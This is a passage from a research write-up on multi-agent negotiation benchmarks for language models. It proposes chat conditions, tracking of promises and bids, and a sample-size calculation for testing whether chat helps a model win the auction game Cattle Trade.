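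Some of the original findings held up. Groups reached more deals when they had fewer parties or when the parties' minimums were lower, and a party told to be greedy got more for itself. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues also say they confirmed that hostile agents harm the group, but their success rates do not show this. With a saboteur that had no particular target, GPT-4o mini's groups reached a deal in 90% of runs, up from 55%, and Qwen's rate stayed at 85%.

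The replication used models from early 2025 or earlier. Two open models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output already succeeded in 90% and 95% of the base games, so the base game would probably not distinguish between current models.

### A design for Cattle Trade with chat

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether chat helps a particular model win at Cattle Trade. The model plays against three other language models, since the rule-based programs can't chat, and these opponents stay the same throughout. The researcher runs four conditions:

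- In the no-chat condition, agents play the published game.
- With public chat, every player can write one short message to the whole table before each auction or trade challenge.
- With private chat, every player can write one short message to each opponent at the same points, and only the recipient sees it.
- With irrelevant chat, players write as they do in public chat, but the program replaces each message with text of the same length on an unrelated subject.

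Players read up to three messages at a time in all the chat conditions. If the model wins more often with public chat than with irrelevant chat, the content of the messages caused the difference. If both raise its win rate equally, the extra text or the act of writing is the more likely cause. Messages from other Cattle Trade games would be a worse control, because a false statement about a cow or a bid could mislead the players.

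The instructions for the chat conditions should say that players can send messages and that these are not binding, without suggesting that the players cooperate. The researcher should use the same shuffled decks and seats in every condition, so that luck with the cards affects all four conditions equally. A fifth condition, in which only the tested model is silent, would measure how much the chat channel helps that model.

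For example, in an auction game with private chat, Player 2 writes to Player 1, "I'll leave you this sheep if you stay out of the next cow auction." Player 1 replies, "Sounds good." Player 2 passes, Player 1 wins the sheep for 50 coins, and three turns later Player 1 bids for a cow. A judge could read "Sounds good" as a promise or as politeness.

A short form beside the message box would make promises explicit. Players could use it to name an animal and state whether they will bid on it. They could break these promises, as in Kramár and colleagues' non-binding games, but a program could compare the promises with the bids. Because the form might encourage promises, it should appear in all chat conditions.

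For each game, the researcher should record:

- the winner, the finishing order and all four scores
- every auction price, and how often each player bids against each of the others
- the target of every trade challenge
- the promises that players made and kept
- players' claims about their money, compared with what they held
- overbids, invalid answers and the amount of text

The bidding records could reveal an alliance even if it never affects who wins. A rise in overbids would suggest that chat distracts the agents. Since the auctions within a game influence each other, the researcher should calculate one rate per game rather than treat 40 auctions as 40 independent results.

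### How many games it takes

Suppose the model wins 25% of its games without chat, and the researcher wants to detect a rise to 35%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size (the power of the test) and a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. With *p*₁ = 0.25, *p*₂ = 0.35 and their average *p* = 0.30, the number of games per condition is:

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

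This gives about 330 games per condition, or 1,320 for all four. If researchers compare each of the three chat conditions with silence and apply a standard correction for three tests, they need about 440 games per condition.

Few published studies have close to that many games. The last column of this table shows how high a model's win rate with chat would have to be for a study with the same number of games to detect the rise from 25% with 80% power. Several of the studies measured something other than wins, so this compares their sample sizes and does not assess their results.

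| | Games or trials per condition | Detectable rise from 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Duffy and colleagues (Diplomacy) | 20 | to 68% |
| Carrasco Pollo and colleagues (Scoreable Games) | 20 | to 68% |
| Albayaydh and Zhao (dividing goods) | 30 | to 60% |
| Xie and colleagues (*M3-BENCH*, per pairing) | 50 | to 52% |
| O'Neill and colleagues (C2C) | 162 | to about 40% |
| Bergemann and colleagues (price bargaining, per pairing) | 600 | to 32% |
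| Kramár and colleagues (Diplomacy with contracts) | 10,000 | to 27% |

Measures other than win rate can require fewer games. Xie and colleagues report that behavioural rates had standard errors below one percentage point after about 30 episodes. A win rate of 25% has a standard error of about 8 points after 30 games, because each game has only one winner. Finishing order and final scores contain more information than wins alone, and using the same decks in every condition may further reduce the number of games needed.

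The main obstacle is the number of tokens required. At the rate Gemini 3 Flash generated them without chat, 1,320 games would take over 360 million tokens for that agent alone. Müller and Müller's program can also run shorter games with fewer kinds of animal, which would reduce the tokens needed for a pilot. The pilot should keep at least three players, since two players have nobody to form an alliance against.
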